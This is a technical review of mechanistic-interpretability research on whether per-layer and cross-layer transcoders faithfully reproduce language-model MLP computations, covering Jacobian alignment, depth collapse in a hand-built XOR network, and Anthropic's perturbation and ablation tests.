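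Nearly all of the transcoders' alignment came from neuron features, the ones that closely match a single neuron. At layer 22 of the 4-billion-parameter model, the full transcoder and its neuron features alone both had an alignment of about 0.3, while the remaining features had about 0.05. The neuron features also matched the full transcoder's alignment almost exactly at other layers, including early ones. In the sparser transcoder for this model, they make up only 22% of active features in the first half of the layers. The remaining features had somewhat higher alignment in the last few layers, and the researchers don't know why.

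The table gives further results for layer 22 of the same model. The last three rows are transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained themselves.

| Transcoder | Variance unexplained | KL divergence | Jacobian alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2, L0 of 47 | 15.6% | 4.59 | 0.202 |
| Gemma Scope 2, L0 of 154 | 10.6% | 1.23 | 0.296 |
| Top-k, 64 active features | 16.6% | 0.77 | 0.276 |
| Top-k, 32 active features | 19.5% | 1.29 | 0.225 |
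| Top-k, 32 active features, initialised from neurons | 20.9% | 1.16 | 0.238 |

(Unexplained variance isn't comparable between the Gemma Scope 2 rows and the others, because the transcoders predict different versions of the MLP's output.)

The sparser Gemma Scope 2 transcoder explains about 84% of the variance in the MLP's outputs, but its alignment of 0.202 corresponds to only about 4% of the Jacobian's squared size. Its outputs therefore match the MLP's much more closely than its responses to small input changes do.

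The transcoders in the last two rows rank differently depending on the score. In the last row, each feature's encoder started near the direction that one neuron reads, instead of at random. This transcoder had worse reconstruction error than the one above it, but better KL divergence and alignment. Its alignment was only slightly better, which is a little surprising, because starting from neurons raised the share of encoders that resemble a neuron's from 11% to 92% in one comparison. If alignment depended only on resemblance to neurons, it should have risen more.

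None of these three transcoders was trained with a Jacobian penalty, so we can't tell from the results how much Olah's method would help on a real model.

### What low alignment means

The neurons had an advantage in this test because each one that Shabalin and Piotrowski kept contributes a term already in the MLP's Jacobian, while a transcoder has to learn its terms from outputs alone. High alignment also doesn't guarantee a good replacement. When they replaced the MLPs of Gemma 3 4B with the most active neurons and no trained correction, the reconstruction error was larger than the variance of the outputs, so always predicting the mean output would have done better. Such errors may not lower alignment, because changing the Jacobian's overall scale doesn't affect the cosine, and adding a constant to the output doesn't affect the Jacobian.

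Training a network to imitate a layer's outputs seems to be a weak way to recover the layer's parts, even when the network is of the same kind. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained ordinary dense MLPs to imitate the one at layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B. A copy with the same number of neurons matched 72.6% of the original's neurons. A copy with an eighth as many could have matched at most 12.5% and matched only 0.9%, yet it still explained about 85% of the variance in the output.

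The low alignment of the other features is harder to interpret, because a feature that combines several neurons scores lower on Jacobian alignment even if it combines them accurately. Suppose a feature reads the sum of the directions $n$ neurons read and writes the sum of the directions they write. If the neurons are equally strong and their directions are at right angles, the feature's alignment with their combined Jacobian is $1/\sqrt{n}$. This is 0.58 for three neurons, which is also the datapoint feature's score, and 0.32 for ten.

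Combining the neurons is a mistake if they work independently, as they do in Olah's toy model, but it may be what a researcher wants if they jointly represent one concept in superposition. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a possible example when Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red". Three neurons at layer 22 were active: one responds to "red" and "transparent", one to colour words, and one to words that sound like "red". One of their transcoders had two features whose strongest activations were all on "red". Each feature's decoder vector was close to a combination of four neurons' output directions, with cosine similarities of 0.85 and 0.78. These features are easier to understand than the neurons, but the researchers are unsure whether the model represents concepts this way.

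Shabalin and Piotrowski give two other reasons to doubt the remaining features. In their Top-k transcoders, those features often stayed close to their random starting values, and most of the features that reappeared after retraining from a different starting point were neuron features. But this evidence is weaker for JumpReLU transcoders, the kind in Gemma Scope 2. Their JumpReLU transcoder had about 262,000 features, of which 67,000 reappeared and only 13,000 were neuron features. Most of the features that reappeared therefore weren't neuron features, and the researchers don't explain them.

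An experiment on arithmetic also suggests that the less neuron-like features can matter. Earlier research had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features in a public transcoder that write to the same part of the layer's output, and subtracted their contributions from the original model. Accuracy on addition fell from 94.3% to 30.6%. Subtracting only the 63 features that closely matched neurons reduced it to 75.2%, while subtracting only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. They conclude that the 24 are artefacts of incomplete training, but subtracting them along with the 63 lowered accuracy by about 45 more points, so they appear to matter when the others are also removed.

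Subtracting a feature is a much larger change than the ones a Jacobian describes. A JumpReLU feature just below its threshold contributes nothing to the Jacobian, yet a small increase in its pre-activation can make its activation jump from zero to well above zero. Shabalin and Piotrowski list as a limitation that they tested faithfulness only to first order, not under interventions. Testing larger changes means altering activations and following the effects through later layers, as Anthropic did with its 18-layer model.

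Alignment at a single layer also can't show whether a replacement skips steps between layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for signs of this in two public CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Features that bore less resemblance to a neuron at the layer they read tended to write more of their output to later layers, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as preliminary evidence that the connections across layers are not faithful to the original model.

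## Cross-layer transcoders that skip intermediate steps

The features of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can write to every later layer, so a CLT can produce a late layer's output directly from early features, even when the original model needed intermediate steps to compute it. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in a tiny network whose weights they had set by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. They call this problem depth collapse, and they then looked for signs of it in real language models.

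### Two steps become one

The network takes four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each of which is +1 or −1. It computes whether (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) is true, where "a XOR b" means that $a$ and $b$ differ. It has two MLP layers with residual connections and no attention. Layer 0 has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

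If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ is 1, and if they are equal, both are 0. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. Layer 1 has a single neuron that combines the results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

Its output is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. Each of these nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so the researchers could remove one without disturbing the others.

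Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly, but none of its layer-1 features was ever active. The layer-0 features produced the final answer directly, through their second set of decoder vectors.

Only eight of the layer-0 features were active on any input. Four of these each correspond to one input combination that makes the whole expression true, and each writes the intermediate values and the final answer together. Each of the other four detects that one of the XORs is false and cancels the intermediate values for that pair. When the expression is true, one feature is active. On the other 12 inputs, two or three are active, and negative contributions to the final answer cancel the positive ones.

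This works as a lookup table, but it leaves out the original's second step. In the original, layer 1 needs the values that layer 0 wrote to compute $i$. An attribution graph built from this CLT would show the inputs causing $i$ directly, with no arrow from the intermediate values to the answer.

A set of per-layer transcoders (PLTs) also reconstructed everything perfectly, and it kept the model's intermediate steps. Its layer-1 encoder read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and its layer-1 features were active only when the expression was true. PLTs can't skip the intermediate steps the way the CLT did, because their layer-0 features don't write to layer 1's output. They could still have gone wrong, since the residual stream at layer 1 also contains $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and a layer-1 feature could have read those instead.

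The CLT's success weakens Olah's argument that matching the original layer by layer limits how far a transcoder's mechanism can diverge. This CLT matches the original at both layers, with correct intermediate values after layer 0 and the correct answer after layer 1, but it can compute that answer from the original inputs instead of from the intermediate values.

### The price of an extra decoder

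A one-layer network can approximate what a deeper one computes, but it usually needs many more units. A sparsity penalty may not discourage this, because it applies to active features, and a lookup table can have a huge number of entries with only a few active at once.

Once a feature is active, writing to more layers adds very little to the penalty. A Top-k CLT doesn't penalize extra decoder vectors at all, because it limits only the number of active features. The tanh penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use does increase with extra decoder vectors, but it depends on the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors. Concatenating $N$ vectors of equal length gives a vector only $\sqrt{N}$ times as long as each one, by Pythagoras' theorem.

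The tanh makes the discount larger. Suppose a feature has one decoder vector, and that the quantity inside the tanh is 2.

| Solution | Penalty (in units of $\lambda$) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| One feature with one decoder vector | 0.964 | |
| The same feature with a second decoder vector of equal length | 0.993 | 0.029 |
| Two such features with one decoder vector each | 1.928 | 0.964 |

Adding a second feature increases the sparsity penalty about 33 times as much as adding a second decoder vector. For weakly active features, where the tanh is nearly linear, the ratio is about 2.4.

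Lange and colleagues suggest adding up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors instead of taking the length of the concatenated vectors, so that $N$ vectors would count $N$ times as much as one. They hadn't tested this. A reader who had tried it on CLTs for Qwen 3 reported little change in how active features were spread over the layers. The tanh may be the reason, because if the sum stays inside it, the second decoder vector in the example adds 0.035 to the penalty instead of 0.029, which is still almost nothing. Giving each decoder vector its own tanh would penalise a second vector as much as a second feature, but it would also penalise features that write to many layers for good reason.

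In the hand-built network, a transcoder that skips intermediate steps can use fewer active features than one that follows the network's actual computation. The comparison covers three solutions, all with perfect reconstruction. Lange and colleagues trained only the middle one, and the feature counts for the other two are calculated.

| Solution | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original's own five neurons, used as features | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
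| The trained CLT | about 2 | 0 | about 2 |
| One layer-0 feature for each of the 12 inputs with at least one true XOR | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

The last solution is the sparsest, and it memorises the data, as the datapoint features in Olah's toy model do. This supports the claim that the penalty rewards shortcuts. But the trained CLT had more active features than the faithful solution would have, so a preference for fewer active features doesn't explain why training produced that CLT. Lange and colleagues had tuned the penalty to give an L0 of 2, and the optimiser may have settled on the first good solution it found.

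Memorising is also unusually easy with 16 inputs and 32 features per layer. The researchers acknowledge that lookup tables may be infeasible for problems with more inputs. If the network checked ten pairs instead of two, the original would need 21 neurons, while a shortcut with one feature for each true combination would need 1,024 features. A feature can't cover two of these combinations without also being active on some false input, because its input before the threshold is a weighted sum. If that sum is high for two of the combinations, it must also be high for at least one mixture of them. Ameisen and colleagues give the same reason for lookup-table features in addition.

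### An input that separates the two

A reader of the study asked for an input on which the CLT gives a very different output from the original, and suggested trying values other than +1 and −1. An invented shortcut of the same kind provides one. It uses four features that read only the original inputs:

$$\hat{\imath} = \sum_{s,\,t \,\in\, \{+1,\,-1\}} \text{ReLU}\big(s(a-b) + t(c-d) - 3\big).$$

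On the 16 training inputs, $a-b$ and $c-d$ are each −2, 0 or 2. If $a \neq b$ and $c \neq d$, one of the four features receives $2+2-3=1$ and the others receive negative numbers, so the output is 1. If $a = b$ or $c = d$, no feature receives more than $2+0-3=-1$, so the output is 0. The shortcut therefore gives the same output as the original on every training input.

Now let the input be $(2, -1, 1, 1)$. In the original, $e = \text{ReLU}(3-1) = 2$ and the other three neurons in layer 0 are 0, so $i = \text{ReLU}(2-1) = 1$. In the shortcut, the largest value any feature receives is $3+0-3=0$, so the output is 0.

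Using more features would not remove every such disagreement. When $a-b$ is 0, the original's output starts to rise when $c-d$ passes 2. When $a-b$ is 1.5, it starts to rise when $c-d$ passes 1.5 and has no bend at 2. A feature that reads only the original inputs switches on along a flat boundary that continues forever, and it bends the output equally sharply everywhere along that boundary. If a set of such features produced the bend at $c-d=2$ when $a-b$ is 0, the bend would also be there when $a-b$ is 1.5. So no finite set of one-step features can match this network on every real-valued input, although a large enough set could come close over any limited range.

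In a reply to another reader, Lange wrote that a one-layer CLT could have perfect reconstruction "always and everywhere" and still be unfaithful. For this network, the claim is true only if "everywhere" means the 16 training inputs.

### Why merge layers at all?

CLT features write to multiple layers because several MLP layers in a row sometimes act like one larger MLP, with each layer adding more of the same vector to the residual stream. This is called cross-layer superposition. PLTs represent it with a separate feature at each layer, while a CLT can represent it with one feature that writes to all of them.

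On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that the graph from per-layer transcoders contained a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT merged them into features at layer 1. Such merging helps explain why paths are shorter in CLT graphs, as on the prompt where they averaged 2.3 steps instead of 3.7.

A shorter graph is easier to read and has fewer links that could be missing. If a transcoder lacks the feature for one link of a seven-step chain, a researcher can't trace the path back past that link. A merged feature avoids this problem by covering several steps at once.

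But in the per-layer graph for the same example, Ameisen and colleagues saw the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark features kept reinforcing each other. The CLT's graph shows none of these interactions. They write that if the original model has them, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful here.

Lange and colleagues propose two ways to distinguish a merged repetition from a skipped step. The first is to compare the directions in which the early and later layers write. If these are almost at right angles, the early layer isn't simply adding more of the same feature. The second is to remove the early layer's contribution from the later layer's input. The behaviour should survive if the layers were acting as one large MLP, and fail if the later layer was using an intermediate result.

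The features in the Copenhagen chain all represent the same thing, but each seems to depend on the one before, so the chain doesn't fit neatly into either category. Merging the features loses little that a reader would want to know, but cutting a link would probably weaken the later ones.

In an August 2025 review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that CLTs also generally had higher replacement scores than PLTs in GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 1B. In GPT-2 small, CLTs scored higher even with the same number of parameters, although PLTs were "not dramatically worse". A higher replacement score is weak evidence of faithfulness, because shorter paths raise it whether the CLT has merged a repeated step or skipped a real one.

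The advantage may not appear in the outputs, either. Chatzoudis and colleagues compared CLTs with per-layer transcoders in a version of CLIP and found very similar accuracy when either replaced the MLPs. They used CLTs for the rest of their work because a CLT shows explicitly how much each layer contributes to later ones. That is useful only if the original model has the same contributions, and the review lists as an open question what cross-layer connections correspond to in that model.

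One compromise would be to let each feature write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a full CLT has 3,240 decoder matrices, while a limit of five layers per feature would leave about 400. Lange and colleagues expect this to prevent the worst cases, where a feature skips most of the model. The limit wouldn't have helped in their hand-built network, where the shortcut spans only two layers.

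### Signs of skipping in language models

Nobody knows the true circuits of a real language model well enough to repeat the toy experiment, so Lange and colleagues tested predictions of their theory instead. If extra decoder vectors add almost no penalty, a CLT should rely more on early features, because they can write to the most layers.

They trained CLTs and PLTs on GPT-2 small, using 100 million tokens of web text and 10,000 features per layer, and adjusted the penalty to give about 12 to 15 active features per layer. The CLT's L0 at layer 0 was often more than three times that of later layers, while the PLTs' L0 was similar at every layer. They trained the PLTs for all layers jointly, with one summed loss, so the difference isn't due to training the layers separately or to the activations themselves.

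The experiment shows that CLTs move features towards the start of the model, but it doesn't show that this makes them skip steps. A CLT that correctly merged every repeated feature into its earliest appearance would also have many active features at layer 0. The researchers acknowledge that a feature that really persists from layer 0 to layer 10 can look identical to a shortcut past the layers in between.

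They also measured where the contributions in attribution graphs come from, using a public CLT and the Gemma Scope transcoders for Gemma-2-2B. For each graph they took the edges with positive weight and calculated the share that starts at features in layers 0 to $n$:

$$C(n) = \frac{\sum_{\ell=0}^{n} \sum_{j \in E_\ell} w_j}{\sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \sum_{j \in E_\ell} w_j},$$

where $E_\ell$ is the set of edges from features in layer $\ell$, $w_j$ is the weight of edge $j$, and $L$ is the last layer. The text gives the number of prompts as 60, while the caption of the resulting graph gives 45. They were a mixture of memorised passages, prompts written for the purpose, and sentences from the internet. With PLTs, the share rose roughly in a straight line, so all layers contributed about equally. With the CLT, nearly all of the contribution came from layers 0 and 1.

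Part of this large difference comes from the measure itself, which assigns each contribution to the layer where a feature reads, not the layers where it writes. If a CLT feature reads at layer 1 and writes to layer 20, its effect at layer 20 counts towards layer 1. A PLT would need a feature at layer 20 to have the same effect.

In the two public CLTs that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined, features that didn't resemble a neuron generally had over 80% of their decoder norm in layers after their own. A feature that wrote equally to its own layer and the next five would also exceed 80%, so this figure isn't alarming by itself. But a distinct group of neuron-like features in late layers had only about 50% of their decoder norm in layers after their own. This contrast suggests that the CLT relies less on writing across layers when its features correspond to something in the original MLP.

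There is also evidence that CLTs don't always collapse. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests a CLT for GPT-2 small on the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The features that most influenced the answer were often in later layers, and the top one for the answer "18" was in layer 8.

The mechanism in the CLT still differed from the known one. Earlier research had found neurons that lower the scores of years before the input year and raise the scores of later ones. The CLT's top feature instead favoured large years, particularly those above 60, with no clear dependence on the input. Another feature contributed only when the input year was between 6 and 14. Several features like these could together produce the right answer, but each handles only some of the cases, like an entry in the XOR lookup table.

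The CLT clearly kept an intermediate step when Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) recounts that the attribution graph contained a "Texas" feature that became active before the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered Sacramento. A direct path that skips the intermediate step isn't always an error. The review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describes a similar prompt on which Gemma-2-2B used the Texas step and also had shortcut paths from Dallas to Austin.

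### One licence, two explanations

Lange and colleagues' most detailed example is a passage from the MIT licence, a standard software licence that is common in training text. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" with almost 100% probability.

The PLTs contained two important groups of features at this point. One promotes forms of the word "sell", and the other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. Together they favour "sell" over both "selling" and "publish". The graph suggests that the model applies its general knowledge of grammar, with a small memorised correction.

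The researchers couldn't find the verb-list features in the CLT. Its graph had a feature that promotes "sell" and another that is active on the commas in this list. Both connected mainly to features in layers 0 and 1 that identify single tokens or are active nearly everywhere. This graph suggests that the model has memorised the passage.

To check that the verb-list features were real, the researchers had a language model write 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features were active in the expected places on 11 of the prompts with lists and on none of the others. Reversing the features at 0.7 times their strength made the model write "selling" instead of "sell". The same intervention had a similar effect on a made-up licence, which the model can't have memorised.

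This is good evidence that Gemma-2-2B has a direction that controls the form of the verb, and that the CLT has no matching feature. It is weaker evidence about how the model completes the real licence. The model could produce that direction from grammar for an unfamiliar list and from memory for the MIT licence, and the intervention would change the verb in both cases. Lange and colleagues accept that the CLT might be right about this passage and that the intermediate structure might be an artifact of the PLTs. They describe all their evidence from language models as indirect.

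A reader objected that the case might show only that the CLT missed one feature. Lange replied that this was the point, since the sparsity penalty makes CLTs more likely to miss features in the middle layers. But a CLT can lack a feature for other reasons, including a dictionary that is too small. Lange also reports that CLTs fail on memorised sequences, which he couldn't explain. Such sequences should have been the easiest text for a lookup table. If the CLT is unusually bad at text like the MIT licence, its graph for that text may not be typical of CLTs in general.

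### Correct predictions or the same steps?

The reader who asked for a new input also disagreed about what faithfulness means, holding that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about what the model will do on inputs unlike the training data. Lange considers faithfulness a stronger requirement. He imagines two models that multiply any two numbers perfectly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. They give the same output on every input, but a description of how one works would be wrong for the other.

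The two definitions agree on the hand-built network, since the shortcut has the wrong steps and gives the wrong output on $(2,-1,1,1)$. They can also disagree in the opposite way to Lange's example. Suppose a layer-1 transcoder feature reads $e+f+g+h$, is active when the sum exceeds 1.5, and writes half the sum. On the 16 training inputs the sum is always 0, 1 or 2, so the feature's output is exactly right, and it reads the right values. On the input $(3,-1,1,1)$ the sum is 3, and the original gives 2 while the transcoder gives 1.5. A transcoder with the right sequence of steps can still be wrong on new inputs because it has the wrong formula for a step.

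I think most of the disagreement disappears if the predictions include what happens when someone alters the model. The two multiplication methods would respond differently to a change in an intermediate value. A researcher who wants to remove a behaviour by editing the model needs these predictions, but one who only wants to know how it will handle unusual text may not.

Šekrst and Geld make a related argument from the philosophy of science. Their paper is mainly about a tool that describes activations in English, but they discuss CLTs as an earlier case of the same problem. They argue that a replacement model is like a laboratory mouse studied in place of a human, and that conclusions carry over only if the two are similar in the relevant way. If similarity is tested by matching outputs, the test is behavioural and can't distinguish between mechanisms that produce the same outputs on it.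 This argument applies well to output agreement, but CLTs are trained to meet a stricter test, which is to match the output of every MLP. The XOR network shows that this test isn't enough either.

They regard interventions on the original model as the best available standard, because the original can respond in a way the explanation didn't predict. But they note that interventions reduce the problem without removing it, since the features researchers manipulate still come from the transcoder.

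The hand-built network shows how this could mislead a researcher. Suppose a CLT feature for the input $(1,-1,1,-1)$ writes 1 to each of $e$, $g$ and $i$. If the researcher subtracts everything the feature writes, at both layers, from the original network's MLP outputs, the answer falls from 1 to 0. The CLT's graph predicts this, so the shortcut appears to be confirmed. If the researcher subtracts only what the feature writes at layer 0 and lets the original network recompute layer 1, the answer also falls to 0. But the graph predicts that it will stay at 1, because nothing at layer 1 of the CLT depends on $e$ or $g$. Whether an intervention exposes the missing step can therefore depend on which layers it is applied to.

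## Anthropic's perturbation tests on an 18-layer model

A local replacement model matches the original's outputs on its own prompt by construction, so the match isn't evidence that the two models share a mechanism. To test whether they do, Ameisen and colleagues changed an activation in both models and compared the effects. They ran this test on their 18-layer research model, using cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) and per-layer transcoders (PLTs) of several sizes. They also ablated features in the original model one at a time and compared the effects with those predicted by their attribution graphs.

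### Making the same change in two models

The test needs a change that means the same thing in both models. Changing a neuron in an MLP wouldn't work, because the replacement has features there instead of neurons. But both models have a residual stream of the same size, so a vector added to one can also be added to the other. For each prompt, the test has four steps:

1. Run both models unaltered and record their activations, which are identical.
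2. Make the same change at one token position in both models and run them again.
3. At each later layer, subtract each model's unaltered activations from its altered ones, which leaves only the effect of the change.
4. Compare the two effects.

If $\Delta^{\ell}$ is the effect at layer $\ell$ in the original and $\hat{\Delta}^{\ell}$ is the effect in the local replacement model, the two scores are

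$$\cos = \frac{\Delta^{\ell} \cdot \hat{\Delta}^{\ell}}{\|\Delta^{\ell}\|\,\|\hat{\Delta}^{\ell}\|}, \qquad \text{NMSE} = \frac{\|\hat{\Delta}^{\ell} - \Delta^{\ell}\|^2}{\|\Delta^{\ell}\|^2}.$$

The cosine compares only the directions of the effects, while the NMSE also depends on their sizes. For extremely small changes across a single layer, the test amounts to comparing Jacobians. Larger changes can also push features across their thresholds, so features that were inactive on the original prompt can become active in the local replacement model.

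The researchers kept attention patterns fixed in the original model as well, so the test can't detect mechanisms that work by changing attention, or penalise the replacement model for leaving them out. In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The attribution graph shows the model copying the letter of the correct option but not how it identified that option, because that step depends on attention. The original and replacement models could agree perfectly on the test even though the graph lacked this step, which is the most interesting one.

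### Which changes are realistic

A perturbation is in-distribution if it gives an activation a value that it could take on ordinary text, and out-of-distribution if it goes well beyond that. This matters because a replacement could respond correctly to every realistic change and still fail on changes that never occur in practice. Ameisen and colleagues used three kinds of perturbation:

- **Encoder directions.** They added a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream. These are the directions to which the replacement model is most sensitive, because moving along an encoder vector changes that feature's input as quickly as possible. The original model may have no special sensitivity to them.
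- **Random directions.** They added a random vector to the residual stream. Much of such a vector may lie in dimensions that the model barely uses.
- **Upstream features.** They changed the activation of a feature in an earlier layer and followed the effects through later layers. The researchers consider this the most realistic of the three, since the change lies along directions that the transcoder learned from real activations.

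The upstream test is also the most relevant to attribution graphs, because an arrow in a graph describes the effect of one feature on another. But even this kind of change can be unrealistic. For example, if the features for "Paris" and "France" are nearly always active together, changing only one creates a combination that ordinary text seldom produces.

### What the two scores measure

Suppose a perturbation moves the original model's activations by (1, 0) and the replacement's by (0.8, 0.6). Both changes have length 1, so their cosine is their dot product, 0.8. The squared error is $0.2^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.4$, and since the original's change has squared length 1, the NMSE is also 0.4. The table shows what happens if the replacement's change has the same direction but a different length.

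| Change in the replacement | Cosine | NMSE |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| (0.4, 0.3), half as large | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| (2.4, 1.8), three times as large | 0.8 | 5.20 |
| (0, 0), no change at all | undefined | 1.00 |

An NMSE above 1 means that the replacement predicts the effect worse than someone who assumed the perturbation did nothing. In general, if $c$ is the cosine and $r$ is the size of the replacement's change divided by the size of the original's, then

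$$\text{NMSE} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc .$$

With a cosine of 0.8, the NMSE exceeds 1 once the replacement's change is more than 1.6 times the size of the true change. If the cosine is at least 0.5, a change that is too small never raises the NMSE above 1. Exaggerated responses therefore worsen this score much more than muted ones.

### Agreement fades over layers

One layer after the perturbation, the average cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the average NMSE was about 0.4, almost the same as in the worked example. Cosine similarity varied with the type and layer of the perturbation. For the largest CLT, with 10 million features, it was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 one layer later.

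These scores are well above chance, because two unrelated high-dimensional vectors usually have a cosine near 0. But they are much worse than you might expect from the same CLT's clean score. Its normalised error when reconstructing MLP outputs on ordinary text was about 11.5%, while its error in predicting the effect of a change was about 40% after just one layer. The two percentages measure different quantities, so we can't subtract one from the other.

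How impressive 0.8 is also depends on which activations the test compares. If it compares whole residual streams, some agreement is automatic, because the residual connection carries the original perturbation forward unchanged in both models. Researchers repeating the test could measure this automatic agreement by adding a third model whose MLP outputs don't respond to the perturbation. If a transcoder scored no better than that model, its score would not be evidence that it captures how the MLPs respond.

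After the first layer, discrepancies between the models compounded significantly. The direction of the effect became gradually less accurate, but its size could be badly wrong, which Ameisen and colleagues describe as "catastrophically detrimental". At worst, the directions of the two effects usually become unrelated, which gives a cosine near 0 and an NMSE of about 2 if their sizes match, but errors in size have no such limit. If each of ten layers made the replacement's change 25% too large, the final change would be more than nine times the correct size, and the NMSE would be about 69 even with a perfect cosine.

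The researchers suspect that frozen normalisation is responsible. The original model divides the residual stream by a number that grows with the stream's length before each component receives it. Suppose the stream has a length of 10, and a perturbation adds a vector of length 7.5 at right angles to it. The new length is 12.5, so the original model divides by 25% more than before. The local replacement model still divides by the old number, so its next component receives an input that is 25% too large.

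If they are right, some of the error in size comes from the way they build the local replacement model and not from the transcoder. Recomputing normalisation at each layer would separate the two causes, but it would also make the connections between features nonlinear, and attribution graphs are easy to calculate because those connections are linear.

### Larger dictionaries did slightly worse

Larger CLTs reconstructed MLP outputs more accurately and predicted the original model's top token more often, about 50% of the time for the largest. Their responses to perturbations didn't improve in the same way. They matched the direction of the original model's perturbation effects about as well across sizes, though the match may have declined slightly for the largest dictionaries when the researchers perturbed upstream features. Larger dictionaries also made worse errors in the magnitude of the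 effects.

Frozen normalisation can't fully explain this trend, because it applies equally to every dictionary. One possible explanation is that larger dictionaries have more room for features that memorise particular inputs, which give the right output with the wrong derivatives. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues later saw a similar pattern in this 18-layer model using a different measure, which is useful support. Larger transcoders seemed to have lower Jacobian alignment. But the decline in direction was mild, and both results come from the same company and research model, so it isn't clear that the trend holds elsewhere.

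CLTs and PLTs had broadly similar cosines. PLTs had a lower NMSE one layer after the perturbation, but in the largest PLT models, errors accumulated slightly faster over the following layers. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that CLTs may benefit from their connections across layers, which leave fewer steps where errors can arise. Because NMSE depends on the size of the perturbation, they scaled each change to a layer-5 feature so that it altered layer 6 by a fixed proportion of layer 6's size.

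This result is relevant to Lange and colleagues' later argument that CLTs skip intermediate steps. If a CLT computes a late result from early features while the original model uses an intermediate value, changing that value should affect the original model but not the CLT. We might then expect CLTs to do clearly worse than PLTs, but they did not. But a minority of skipped steps might not show up in an average over many features, and PLTs may have other faults that lower their scores.

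### Changing a feature in the original model

The other tests in the appendix check whether the attribution graph's predictions hold in the original model. This requires a way to change a CLT feature in a model that doesn't contain it, which is difficult because the feature writes to many layers.

The obvious method is to subtract the feature's output at each layer as the model runs, but this can remove the same effect twice. Suppose a feature writes 1 unit to layer 1 and 1 unit to layer 2, and in the original model, layer 2 writes its unit only because it reads the unit from layer 1. Subtracting the feature's output at layer 1 already stops layer 2 from writing its unit. Subtracting another unit at layer 2 then lowers that layer's output to −1 instead of 0. The total change is 3 units, although the feature accounted for only 2.

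Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a method they call constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, calculate all the altered MLP outputs in that range in advance, and hold the MLPs to those values. If feature $i$ has activation $a_i$ and they multiply it by $M$, the output of each layer $\ell$ in the range becomes

$$\tilde{y}^{\ell} = y^{\ell} + (M - 1)\,a_i\,W_{\text{dec},i}^{\to \ell},$$

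where $y^{\ell}$ is the layer's output in the unaltered run and $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\to \ell}$ is the feature's decoder vector for that layer. Setting $M$ to 0 removes the feature. After the range ends, the MLPs calculate their outputs normally, so they can respond to the change.

The disadvantage is that nothing inside the range can respond to the perturbation. If the range covers layers 1 to 5, a change at layer 1 may alter a feature at layer 3, but that feature's influence on layers 4 and 5 is at least partly lost because the researchers have already fixed those layers' outputs. Extending the range to the whole model would capture everything the perturbed feature writes, but it would also fix every MLP's output, so the experiment would test nothing.

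The range of patched layers can therefore determine whether an experiment exposes a fault. In Lange and colleagues' hand-built network, patching only the first layer would reveal the CLT's missing step, but patching both layers would hide it.

An alternative, iterative patching, recomputes the features inside the range after each change, then puts the resulting residual stream back into the original model. This captures the indirect effects that constrained patching misses, but inside the range those effects come from the transcoder rather than the original model's MLPs. Errors can also cascade as the transcoder repeatedly encodes and decodes its own output. The researchers prefer constrained patching for checking the arrows in a graph because it alters the model more precisely.

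### Does the graph predict what an ablation does?

Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the KL divergence between the ablated and unablated predictions. They compared three ways of predicting which ablations would have the largest effect. The best predictor was a feature's total influence on the output, which adds up every path through the graph, followed by its direct connection to the output and then its activation. The multi-step paths therefore carry some real information, because leaving them out made the predictions worse.

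Another experiment tested how features influence one another. The researchers again used 20 prompts and removed each feature over a range of three layers, starting with the layer the feature reads. They recorded how much the activations of later features changed, as a fraction of their original values, and compared these changes with the influence in the graph. The average Spearman correlation was 0.72.

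A Spearman correlation compares two rankings and equals 1 if they are the same. If five target features were ranked by predicted effect, and the third turned out to have the largest effect while the others stayed in order behind it, the correlation would be 0.70, close to 0.72. Rankings this close are useful for deciding which parts of a graph to study. In three example prompts, the researchers also found relatively few pairs with high influence and no effect, or with low influence and a large effect.

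The correlation is a weaker test than it may appear. Influence in these graphs has no sign, so the researchers used only the size of the measured effect. If the graph showed one feature activating another, but removing the first made the second much more active, the experiment would still count this as a large effect that the graph had predicted.

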